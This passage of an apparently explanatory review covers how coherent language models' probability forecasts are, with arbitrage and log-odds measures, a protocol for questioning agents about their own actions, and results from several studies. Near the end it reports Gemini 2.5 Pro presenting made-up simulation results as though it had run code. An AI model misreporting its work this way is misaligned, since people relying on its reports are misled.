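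| **Across actions** | | |
| A quiet night is equally probable whichever action is supposed | Doesn't bind | Binds, because the action can't change the night |
| P(O) is the average of the forecasts for each action, weighted by the act probabilities | Binds, but doesn't constrain an action with probability 0 | Binds in general only if nothing influences both choice and outcome |
| P(O and A) equals P(A) times the forecast for O | Binds | Only the looser limits bind: at least P(O and A), at most P(O and A) + P(not A) |

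## How is incoherence measured?

A language model's forecasts are rarely perfectly consistent with each other, so an operator needs to know how large an inconsistency is. Paleka and colleagues note that nobody would discard an election model for giving a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next.

A Dutch book alone doesn't measure how incoherent forecasts are, because the bettor's winnings depend on the size of the stakes. If the database agent will trade any amount at fixed prices, a bettor who can win 11 cents can win 11 million dollars by multiplying every stake. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) records only whether a book exists. Other researchers limit the winnings by letting prices move as the bettor trades or by capping the stakes. Researchers can also measure the gap between two forecasts directly, without a bettor.

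### Prices that move

Paleka and colleagues treat each forecast as the opening price of a *logarithmic market maker*, a trader who always quotes a price and changes it as people trade. A bettor who moves an event's price from p to p′ receives

- log p′ − log p if the event happens, and
- log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't,

using natural logarithms and counting in dollars. Pushing a price further towards the truth earns less and less, while pushing it the wrong way can cost any amount. The *arbitrage metric* is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee by choosing new prices.

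Suppose a forecaster gives an event 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The second forecast implies 0.4 for the event, so the bettor moves both prices to a compromise of about 0.45. If the event happens, the bettor loses 0.106 on one price and gains 0.117 on the other. If it doesn't, the bettor gains 0.096 and loses 0.086. The profit is about 0.01 either way. For a forecast p and a forecast q for the negation, the general formula is

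V = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as inconsistent if V is at least 0.01, so this pair is right at the threshold. They admit that the threshold is a choice.

The product rule has a similar formula. With a for P(A), b for P(O | A) and c for P(O and A),

V = −2 log( √(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c)) ).

The database agent's forecasts of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.25 give 0.020, twice the threshold. A conditional question works like a called-off bet, and the bettor makes the same profit in all three cases:

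| Price, before and after | Migration and outage | Migration, no outage | No migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.70 to 0.717 | +0.0241 | +0.0241 | −0.0586 |
| O given A: 0.20 to 0.263 | +0.2757 | −0.0827 | 0 |
| O and A: 0.25 to 0.189 | −0.2801 | +0.0783 | +0.0783 |
| **Total** | **+0.0197** | **+0.0197** | **+0.0197** |

The algebra for the law of total probability is unwieldy, so Paleka and colleagues solve for the prices numerically. With the agent's forecasts of 0.30, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.7, the profit is about 0.031.

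They apply the metric to ten checks, each on a small group of related questions:

| Check | What a coherent forecaster satisfies |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(X) + P(not X) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(X) = P(Y) if X and Y mean the same |
| Consequence | P(X) ≤ P(Y) if X implies Y |
| And-or | P(X) + P(Y) = P(X or Y) + P(X and Y) |
| And | P(X and Y) is at most the smaller of P(X) and P(Y), and at least P(X) + P(Y) − 1 |
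| Or | P(X or Y) is at least the larger of P(X) and P(Y), and at most P(X) + P(Y) |
| But | P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y and not X) |
| **Conditional** | P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) |
| **Double conditional** | P(X) × P(Y given X) × P(Z given X and Y) = P(X and Y and Z) |
| **Expected evidence** | P(X) = P(X given Y) × P(Y) + P(X given not Y) × P(not Y) |

The three checks in bold matter most for agents because only they test conditional forecasts. The double conditional suits plans with several steps, such as a migration that causes an outage, which then causes data loss. Using several checks also makes it harder for an agent to pass by giving uninformative answers. An agent that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks, but it fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

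Paleka and colleagues also have a *frequentist metric*, which compares an inconsistency with the noise of an honest but imprecise forecaster. This hypothetical forecaster would simulate the world 400 times and report how often each event occurred, so its forecasts would disagree slightly by chance. The metric divides the size of the inconsistency by a term that reflects how much chance variation to expect. The result counts as a violation if it exceeds 2.58 standard deviations of that forecaster's noise, which is 0.129 on their scale. The database agent scores 0.21 on the product rule, or about 4.2 standard deviations, so 400 simulations would hardly ever produce such an inconsistency by chance.

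### Stakes with a cap

The checks above look at a few questions at a time, and forecasts can pass all of them and still be incoherent. Suppose an agent gives a disk fault, a network fault and a configuration error a probability of 0.5 each, and says that no two of them can happen together. The probabilities of any two add up to 1, which is coherent, but all three add up to 1.5, and the total for events that can't happen together can't be more than 1.

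Andrews and Sarkar avoid this problem by testing all the forecasts at once. They first list the *atoms*, the most detailed outcomes that the questions can tell apart. Next they write a table, called an *incidence matrix*, with a 1 wherever an event happens in an atom and a 0 wherever it doesn't. For the database agent there are four atoms:

| Bet and price | Migration and outage | Migration, no outage | Outage, no migration | Neither |
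|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| O, 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| O and A, 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| O given A, 0.20 | 1 | 0 | void | void |

A bettor who stakes b on an event with price p gains b × (1 − p) in the atoms marked 1 and loses b × p in those marked 0. A negative b is a bet against the event. A computer then finds the stakes that maximize the bettor's profit in the worst atom, with the absolute values of the stakes adding up to at most 1. This is a *linear program*, a standard type of problem that software solves exactly.

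In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model forecasts a stock's return for the next day, measured in standard deviations. It assigns a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is less than the third. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of the narrow ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one makes 0.011 whatever the stock does.

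The guaranteed profit also equals the distance from the stated forecasts to the nearest coherent ones, where distance means the largest change to any single forecast. The profit can't be larger than this. If a coherent set of forecasts lies within 0.05 of every stated forecast, then by the coherent set the bettor's expected profit is at most 0.05 per unit staked, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed an expected one. The minimax theorem shows that the bettor can guarantee a profit equal to the distance. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, traces normalized Dutch-book losses to work by Schervish and colleagues in 2002, and the link with distance to De Bona and Finger in 2015.

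Andrews and Sarkar's program covers only plain events, which isn't enough for an agent. The first three rows of the table are coherent by themselves, so the program would give the database agent a score of zero. The last row is an extension that adds called-off bets.

With P(A) = 0.7, P(O | A) = 0.2 and P(O and A) = 0.25, the extended program gives 0.05. It uses the same bets as the Dutch book in the first section, which guaranteed a profit of 0.11 with one ticket on "O and A", one on O given A, and 0.2 of a ticket on A. Dividing that profit by the total of 2.2 tickets gives 0.11 / 2.2 = 0.05.

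The nearest coherent forecasts put the migration at 0.75 and "O and A" at 0.20, each 0.05 away from the agent's answer. They imply 0.267 for an outage given a migration, which is 0.067 away from the agent's 0.2. The program multiplies this gap by the probability of a migration, because the bet is void without one, and 0.067 × 0.75 is also 0.05. This weighting is awkward for own-action forecasts, because the less likely an agent is to take an action, the less its forecasts conditional on that action count towards the score.

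Adding the agent's other two forecasts, P(O) = 0.30 and P(O | not A) = 0.05, leaves the score at 0.05. The program measures only the worst violation, so the score rises only if new questions reveal a worse one. An agent with one bad forecast among fifty can therefore get the same score as an agent with fifty bad ones.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) notes that if a model passes the program's check, no further test of the same answers could show its probabilities to be incoherent. But the number of atoms can double with every question, so twenty unrelated yes-or-no events have more than a million atoms. Dragonevskiy points out that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of questions, though this hardly matters with one outcome and a handful of actions.

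### The gap in log-odds

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests only the law of total probability and uses no bets. Potash asks a model for the probability of an outcome, then for the probability of each case and of the outcome given that case, and recomputes the outcome's probability from the second set of answers. The *residual* is the difference in log-odds between the direct and the recomputed forecast, where the log-odds of p are log(p / (1 − p)).

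For the database agent, the direct forecast of an outage is 0.30 and the recomputed one is 0.155. Their log-odds are −0.85 and −1.70, so the residual is about 0.85. A positive residual means that the direct forecast is higher than the recomputed one.

Log-odds stretch the probability scale near 0% and 100%. Moving from 1% to 2% counts about as much as moving from 33% to 50%, which makes sense if doubling a risk matters more than adding one percentage point. Near 50%, a log-odds residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

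Recomputing the forecast for an imposed action requires the back-door formula. Potash's causal questions compare a model's direct answer about an imposed treatment with the formula's result. He also checks that the probabilities of the cases add up to 1. If an agent said 0.7 for migrating and 0.4 for not migrating, part of the residual would come from that mistake rather than from its outage forecasts.

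### Noise or incoherence?

A residual of 0.85 on one occasion might be a fluke of phrasing. Potash therefore puts some of his questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...". He treats each residual as a constant for that question plus noise that depends on the wording, and estimates the two separately:

- noise² = the average, over questions, of the variance of the residual across wordings
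- persistent² = the average, over questions, of the squared mean residual, minus noise² / 3

The subtraction is necessary because a mean of three noisy numbers is still noisy. Without it, a model whose answers only varied randomly would seem to have a persistent fault. If the result is negative, Potash sets it to zero.

Two invented agents show the difference. Both have a residual of 0.85 the first time somebody asks:

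| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Mean | Noise | Persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Erratic agent | 0.85 | −0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0 |

Averaging several answers would help the erratic agent and do nothing for the steady one. (One question is far too few for a real estimate. Potash uses 83 instances, and his error bars are still wide.)

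Persistent incoherence can be a constant bias or vary from question to question. An operator can correct for a direct forecast that is always 0.3 above the one recomputed from its parts, but no single correction will work if the direct forecast is too high for migrations and too low for backups. Potash separates the two kinds of incoherence by subtracting the square of the average bias from the square of the persistent residual.

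A model that gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated word for word may still change its answer when the question is reworded, so repetition can't replace rewording. In Andrews and Sarkar's main experiment, 95% of a model's answers were identical across five repeats, so repetition would have revealed almost no noise.

Researchers disagree about whether sensitivity to wording is noise. Potash subtracts it from measured incoherence. Paleka and colleagues count it as a violation, since under their paraphrase check a bettor can make a sure profit of 0.095 against forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4 for the same event. Dragonevskiy also requires the price to be the same in every wording that a deployer declares equivalent. Potash's approach is more useful to an operator deciding whether to ask again, but sensitivity to wording is part of the problem for an operator worried that somebody will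 choose the wording to get a particular answer. It's best to report incoherence both with and without the subtraction.

### Where the measures disagree

The database agent's forecasts are clearly incoherent on all three measures, but the measures rank violations differently. In the last three rows below, a forecaster gives two different probabilities for the same event:

| Forecasts that should match | Capped stakes | Moving prices | Log-odds gap |
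|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent, product rule: 0.25 and 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.72 |
| Database agent, total probability: 0.30 and 0.155 | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.41 |
| 0.11 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 2.50 |
| 0.01 and 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0 (4.6 without clipping) |

The capped-stakes measure scores 0.50 against 0.40 the same as 0.11 against 0.01, although the two risk estimates in the second pair differ by a factor of eleven. The other two measures give the second pair a much higher score. Paleka and colleagues designed theirs partly for this reason.

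All three measures can miss the last pair, a hundredfold disagreement about a rare event. With moving prices, the profit falls just short of the 0.01 threshold. With capped stakes, it is no larger than rounding to whole percentages can produce. Potash raises every forecast below 0.01 to 0.01 before taking log-odds, so the two forecasts become equal. This clipping prevents a forecast of exactly 0 from having infinite log-odds, and it does little harm for most questions. But an agent about to run a command that might delete the only backup needs a forecast that distinguishes 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. An operator who cares about such risks should lower the clipping level, ask for enough decimal places and check the ratio of the two forecasts.

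The effect of rounding is easiest to limit with capped stakes, because the score is a distance. Andrews and Sarkar ask for four decimal places, so rounding moves a forecast by at most 0.00005 and can add no more than that to the profit. With whole percentages, the limit is 0.005. An agent that answers only in steps of five percentage points could score 0.025 through rounding alone, which is half the database agent's 0.05. Log-odds have no such simple limit, because the effect of rounding depends on the forecast. Rounding 1.4% to 1% changes the log-odds by 0.34, while rounding 50.4% to 50% changes them by 0.016.

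### Asking an agent in mid-task

These researchers questioned models that were only forecasting. Applying their measures to an agent partway through a job takes more care, because the agent's situation changes as it works and a question can alter what it does next.

The closest published procedure is by Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They stopped coding agents after 25%, 50% and 75% of their steps and had a second agent, built on the same model, estimate the chance of success from the record so far. The second agent could read files but not change them or run code. The researchers asked about overall success, not about the agent's alternative actions, and didn't check the forecasts for coherence. No published experiment appears to have both asked for forecasts about alternative actions and checked them for coherence. The protocol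 below therefore combines separately published methods, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Freeze the agent just before a decision. The frozen state must contain everything that affects what happens next. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) lists the state of the environment, the history that the agent can see and the number of steps it has left. From such a state, the agent's true chances of success after each possible action obey the law of total probability, so its forecasts should too.

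2. Make a copy for each question. Copying the conversation is simple: *Second Thought* (2026) gives each branch of an agent an identical snapshot of the conversation and a short instruction of its own. If the agent may inspect the server before answering, the operator must copy the server as well. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes live forking of an agent's sandbox, which avoids relaunching every tool from a saved file. Like Kaddour and colleagues' second agent, the copies should have read-only access.

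3. List the actions and define the outcome. "Not migrating" could mean waiting until tomorrow or handing the job to an engineer, and nobody can impose "not A" without choosing one of them. Each alternative needs its own questions. The wording should also settle what counts as an outage, by when, and whether the agent carries on as usual after the action.

4. Say what "if" means. Potash's questions offer two models. One asks the forecaster to suppose that it learns a fact from a completely reliable check. The other supposes that a treatment takes place "regardless of" the factor that normally influences it. For the database agent, these become "Suppose you learn from a reliable log that you migrated tonight" and "Suppose the migration starts tonight, regardless of what you would have chosen". As the previous section explained, an exact copy should give similar answers to both. A large gap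 suggests that the agent misread the question or suspects an influence that it can't see.

5. Ask every question in at least three wordings, and change nothing else. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions, since forecasts given in the role of a cautious reviewer and in that of an eager engineer need not agree. Small differences elsewhere in the prompt matter too. Andrews and Sarkar found that forecasts for the next day were more coherent when the introduction mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned two.

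6. Score the answers. Forecasts on learning of an action go into the linear program as called-off bets, and the residuals from the different wordings give the noise and the persistent part. Forecasts for imposed actions need the looser limits from the previous section. The operator should report the list of questions and the rounding along with the score.

With two actions and one outcome, this takes nine questions. Two cover the probability of each action, two cover the probabilities of an outage and of no outage, one covers the probability of both a migration and an outage, and four cover the probability of an outage under each action on both readings of "if". Using three wordings of each question brings the total to 27 copies.

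The main alternative is to ask for all the forecasts in one session. This takes less compute, but the agent can see its earlier answers and calculate later ones to fit. When Andrews and Sarkar asked a model for all fourteen forecasts at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. A joint session shows whether the agent can reconcile its forecasts when asked, while separate copies show whether the forecasts agree when nothing prompts it to reconcile them, as when it estimates one risk at noon and another at midnight. Running both would distinguish an agent that doesn't compare its forecasts from one that can't make them consistent.

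In a sandbox, the operator can also make several hundred copies of the agent take an action it rejected, and count the outages. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a similar method in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarting agents from reconstructed points in a failed task to estimate the chance of success from each point. With 400 runs, an operator could measure a 20% risk to within about four percentage points, and could then check whether the agent's forecasts are accurate as well as coherent. For a live company database, the measurement would be only as good as the sandbox's imitation of that night's traffic.

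## Do language models' probability judgments obey the laws of probability?

Language models' probability judgments mostly don't obey the laws of probability, although the best models of late 2026 come close when a question contains all the evidence they need. In the experiments, models answered questions about the weather, elections, stock returns and invented factories. No question was about an action the model itself might take, so any conclusions about own-action forecasts are extrapolated from general forecasts.

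### Errors like people's

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather on a random day in England, such as rain and cold. The other half were political, such as Britain leaving the EU and Greece leaving the EU. For each pair, A and B, they asked the models for the probability of A, of B, of both, of either, and of each without the other.

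They then combined the answers into sums that equal zero for any coherent forecaster. Two of these are:

- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

Sums with as many plus terms as minus terms, like the upper one, averaged near zero. Sums with one extra plus term, like the lower one, were positive, and those with two extra were higher still. Psychologists had already found the same pattern in people.

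Zhu and Griffiths explain it with a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. A forecaster imagines a few cases, counts how often the event happens in them, and then pulls the result towards one half, because a small sample is unreliable. Suppose it imagines eight cases and gives the pull the weight of two more. On average it then reports 0.8 × p + 0.1 for an event whose underlying probability is p:

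| Event | Underlying probability | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| B and not A | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| A or B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The reported probabilities are incoherent even though the underlying ones are coherent. The lower sum is 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10. The distortions cancel in the upper sum, which is 0.34 + 0.34 − 0.18 − 0.50 = 0. A researcher who checked only the upper sum would therefore find nothing wrong.

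The theory is a conjecture about language models, and Zhu and Griffiths admit that a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the imagined cases, also fits the pattern. The models weren't simply answering 0.5 to everything, which would fit it too. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated questions, the answers varied most for events with middling probabilities, as people's do. The larger models deviated less than the smaller ones, though none was fully coherent.

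Paleka and colleagues moved from averages to individual failures. They took questions from two prediction sites and from news articles, had GPT-4o write logically related ones, and put each question to the forecaster separately. For each of their ten checks they used 200 groups of questions from the prediction sites and 300 from the news. These are the failure rates for o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024:

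| Check | Prediction sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% |
| And-or | 65% | 57% |
| And | 24% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% |
| But | 60% | 63% |
| **Conditional** | 41% | 66% |
| **Double conditional** | 30% | 54% |
| **Expected evidence** | 47% | 45% |

The failures were large, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.06, six times the threshold for a failure. The lower failure rates for "consequence" and "and" don't show that o1-mini handled those relations better, because those checks accept a range of answers, while the negation check has only one exactly right answer. For example, a forecaster that gives X a probability of 0.3 and Y 0.6 can give "X and Y" anything from 0 to 0.3 and still pass.

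Some of the failures may be due to errors in the questions. A language model wrote the negations and combinations, and another model call screened out the ones that didn't match. Any mismatch that the screening missed would count against the forecaster. But such mismatches seem unlikely to explain failure rates above 50% on something as simple as negation.

### Fourteen questions about one stock

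Andrews and Sarkar avoided mismatched questions by building all their events from numbers. They showed a model a stock's last 60 daily returns, without naming the company, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation above and below it. Each event was a combination of one, two or three of these ranges, which gives 14 events. The model forecast each one in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date.

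The most coherent of the 15 models tested was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. A bettor could guarantee an average profit of 0.002 per unit staked against it. This profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecasts, so shifting each answer by about 0.2 percentage points would have made a typical set coherent. Against the least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, the guaranteed profit averaged 0.199, so at least one forecast in a typical set would have had to move by about 20 percentage points.

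Even GPT-OSS-120B wasn't perfectly coherent. The guaranteed profit was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in six, far more than rounding can explain. The average guaranteed profit also rose to between 0.007 and 0.008 when Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single trading day two, five or ten years away.

Language models gave less coherent probabilities when the questions had more logical links between them. A longer list offers more opportunities for a mistake, so Andrews and Sarkar compared lists of equal length. Each had four events about one stock alone and four about two stocks together. In the linked lists, the four joint events divided up one of the single-stock events. For instance, "stock A falls sharply" splits into four cases, one for each range that stock B's return could fall in, and their probabilities must add up to the probability that stock A falls sharply.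 In the other lists, each joint event was part of a different single-stock event, so no such sum applied.

The linked lists gave a guaranteed profit about 0.001 higher. A similar comparison across two days, instead of two stocks, gave a difference of 0.002, as large as the model's average on the original 14 questions. The model's answers violated the law of total probability, which matters most for comparing actions.

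The kind of evidence mattered as well. A table counting how many past returns fell in each range made GPT-OSS-120B more coherent. Naming the company made it slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline made it much less so. That is an awkward result for anyone hoping that a better-informed forecaster will automatically be a more consistent one. (Irrelevant remarks had an effect too, which a later section covers.)

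### Russia's share of Donbas

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Linus Filbry, Luckeciano Melo and Yarin Gal tested three models on real forecasting questions. They built ten scenarios for each of three laws: negation, consequence and paraphrase. When they put every question to a fresh conversation, models broke the law in more than half of the scenarios, for almost every combination of model and law. Some of the answers:

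| Model | Question | Answer | Related question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who isn't a Democrat win? | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will it *not* do so? | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026? | 60% | At least 75%? | 80% |
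| Gemma 4 31B | Will Nvidia's stock close below $150 on any day in 2026? | 70% | Below $140? | 80% |

The headline figure somewhat overstates the incoherence. Filbry and colleagues counted every deviation, however small, so the election answers, which add up to 105%, count as much as the Taiwan answers, which add up to 123%. Under Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage metric, which has a threshold of 0.01, the election answers would pass with a profit of 0.0025 and the Taiwan answers would fail with 0.079. Each consequence scenario also had six thresholds, which gives 15 pairs of answers that could be inconsistent.

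Some of the question pairs don't quite match, either. In one pair, whether Elon Musk will still be Tesla's chief executive on January 1 is meant to be the negation of whether he will "be removed" before 2027. If he resigned, the answer to both could be no. In another, courts "blocking" a rule and "striking it down" are meant to be the same event, but a court can block a rule temporarily while it considers the case, so a coherent forecaster could give the two questions different probabilities.

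None of this excuses the Donbas answer. Nobody can control 75% of a region without controlling 70% of it.

When the researchers asked the related questions in one conversation, most of the failures disappeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma in one of the 30.

### When the model must infer something hidden

The most recent test, by Potash, gave models everything they needed and then made them work for the answer. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The prompt also gives the base rate of such closures, the share of sources that are careful and each source's record, but doesn't say which kind of source the *Vigoum Gazette* is. The correct probability that the plant will close is 0.307. The correct probability that the *Gazette* is careful is 0.258, and the plant closes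 with probability 0.114 if it is and 0.374 if it isn't. These fit the law of total probability:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

A model answers each part in a separate call. In other items, the hidden fact is which fault a pump has, or whether one claim in a chain is true. The names are invented so that models can't answer from memory. Some versions give every probability as a number, while others use only words such as "usually".

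Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The table shows the average gap between each model's direct and recomputed forecasts, and its persistent incoherence:

| Model | Average gap, percentage points | Average gap, log-odds | Persistent incoherence, log-odds (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0 to 0.14) | 500 |
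| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did very well, with half of their gaps at or below about half a percentage point. GPT-6.1 Sol's persistent incoherence is statistically detectable but tiny.

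DeepSeek's persistent incoherence is larger than its average gap because its gaps were almost zero on most items but large on a few, and the persistent measure squares the gaps, which gives the large ones a lot of weight. An operator who checked such a model on only a few questions would probably conclude that it was coherent.

Gemini and GLM had the same average gap in log-odds. When the wording of an item changed, GLM's answers mostly scattered around the coherent value, while Gemini's tended to err in the same direction. But the intervals overlap, so this difference could be weaker than it looks.

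The models don't share a bias. Haiku's direct forecasts were on average higher than the recomputed ones, and Gemini's were lower. This fits poorly with Zhu and Griffiths, who found a single human-like pattern in all four of their models and suggested that it comes from the way all such models learn to predict text. The tests used different identities, so the newer result doesn't refute the older one. No single correction would work for every model, or even for one, because most of the persistent incoherence varied from item to item.

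Long chains of inference caused more difficulty than vague language did. On the pump items without numbers, Gemini and Haiku had average gaps of only 0.08 and 0.11 in log-odds. On the chained claims without numbers, the gaps were 0.64 and 0.80. A gap of 0.80 is the difference between 50% and 69%. When the chained items stated every number, the gaps fell to 0.17 and 0.38, so vague wording also widened the gaps when the chain was long.

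More reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least, while DeepSeek wrote over 30 times as much and came third. Comparing different companies' models gives only weak evidence, so Potash also asked each model the same question in three wordings. The wording that drew out more reasoning didn't make any of the seven models' answers more or less coherent.

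### Questions about imposed actions

Five of Potash's items ask for interventional probabilities, the kind that an agent needs when somebody orders an action. In one, a laboratory has recorded 500 batteries from an older and a newer production line. Technicians chose whether to charge each battery slowly or fast. The table in the prompt shows how many kept more than 80% of their capacity:

| | Slow charging | Fast charging |
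|---|---|---|
| Older line | 22 of 108 | 20 of 113 |
| Newer line | 182 of 233 | 31 of 46 |

Among the batteries charged slowly, 204 of 341 kept their capacity, or 59.8%. But the technicians used slow charging mostly on the newer batteries, which last longer anyway. The back-door formula instead weights the two lines by their shares of all 500 batteries:

0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 = 0.526.

So if somebody picks a battery at random and charges it slowly, the probability is 52.6%.

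With two charging methods for each of five items, and seven models, there are 70 direct answers to compare with the models' own adjustments. In 68 of them, the two agreed almost perfectly. The two exceptions came from different models on the same item:

| Model and question | Its answer | Observed rate in the records | Result of its own back-door adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, slow charging imposed | 0.6735 | 132 of 196 = 0.6735 | 0.605 |
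| GLM 5.3, fast charging imposed | 0.375 | 39 of 104 = 0.375 | 0.275 |

Both models gave the observed rate to the last digit, answering a question about an imposed treatment as if it were about the existing records. Yet each gave every part of the adjustment correctly when asked for the parts separately, and each answered correctly for the other charging method in the same item, so missing knowledge did not cause either error. An operator could have caught either error with the back-door check, without knowing the true answer.

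This is somewhat encouraging for agents' forecasts about their own actions. But the models were told that only the production line influenced both the technicians' choice and the result, and they were given a complete table of counts. An agent deciding whether to migrate a database has neither that assurance nor such a table. The models were judging the technicians' actions, so they never had to separate an action's effect from their own reasons for choosing it. The evidence also comes from only five items.

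### Changing one's mind consistently

Forecasts also have to stay consistent as evidence comes in. By Bayes' theorem, which follows from the product rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the database agent gives equal probabilities to a busy night and a quiet one, and estimates that a traffic alarm goes off on 60% of busy nights and 20% of quiet ones. If the alarm goes off, the probability of a busy night should be 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75, so an answer of 0.9 would contradict the agent's earlier estimates.

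In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) asked a model for its starting probabilities and for the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. From these they calculated what its updated probabilities should be, then measured how far the model's actual update was from that, a distance they call the "information processing gap". Some methods of presenting evidence led to almost perfectly Bayesian updates, but with others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb.

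The rule of thumb often did better on the task itself than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen, Jörke and colleagues conclude that the probabilities going into the calculation were wrong. The alarm example shows how that can happen. If the alarm goes off on only one quiet night in fifteen, the correct answer is 0.9. The agent's incoherent update would then be right, and its mistake would be the 20% it gave for quiet nights. An exact calculation from that 20% would have carried the mistake into the forecast.

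Filbry and colleagues reached a different result. They had models identify invented proteins from experiments, with every necessary probability stated in the prompt, and also play Twenty Questions about animals. When models answered without reasoning first, they ended up assigning the right answer a probability over 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian reasoner did. The two findings are compatible if exact updating helps only when the input probabilities are good. The protein task supplied correct probabilities, and models are unlikely to be badly wrong about simple facts about animals, such as whether a shark swims.

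One protein example shows the kind of mistake the models made. Four proteins were equally likely at the start. A measurement then practically ruled out two of them and was about 29 times as probable under a third, Xylocorein, as under the fourth, which makes Xylocorein's probability 0.967. Gemma 4 31B, answering immediately, picked the right protein but gave it a probability of only 0.643. With reasoning on, it calculated 0.967.

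Reasoning wasn't enough for a harder version of the problem that has no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that the problem required a computer simulation, but it couldn't run one and reported made-up results as though it had. It gave a probability of 0.847 for a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. Once the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and answered 0.266. An agent that can run code therefore has an advantage over a model that can only generate text, as long as it uses the code for its forecasts.

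### Why do the studies disagree?

Models appear to contradict themselves most of the time in some of these experiments and to be consistent to within two percentage points in others. Part of the difference arises because some researchers count every deviation while others measure its size. The rest comes from differences in the task, the model and how the questions are asked, and the evidence is better for some of these factors than for others.

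The evidence that coherence depends on the task is the strongest, because several experiments changed the task while keeping the model the same. Haiku's average gap was 0.11 on one kind of item and 0.80 on another. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when it saw a headline. Models generally do well when they can calculate the answer from numbers they are given, and badly when they have to turn a loose collection of facts into a number. Forecasts about Taiwan are the second kind of task, and an agent's forecasts about a live server usually are too.

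Coherence also depends on how the questions are asked, as the contrast between separate and shared conversations shows. But separate sessions don't make incoherence inevitable. Potash used separate calls throughout, and GPT-6.1 Sol was still within 1.5 percentage points of coherence on average. Every call contained the same records, so the model could reach the same view of the textile plant each time. The Taiwan question came with no evidence, so a model had to form a new view in each session from whatever the wording suggested.

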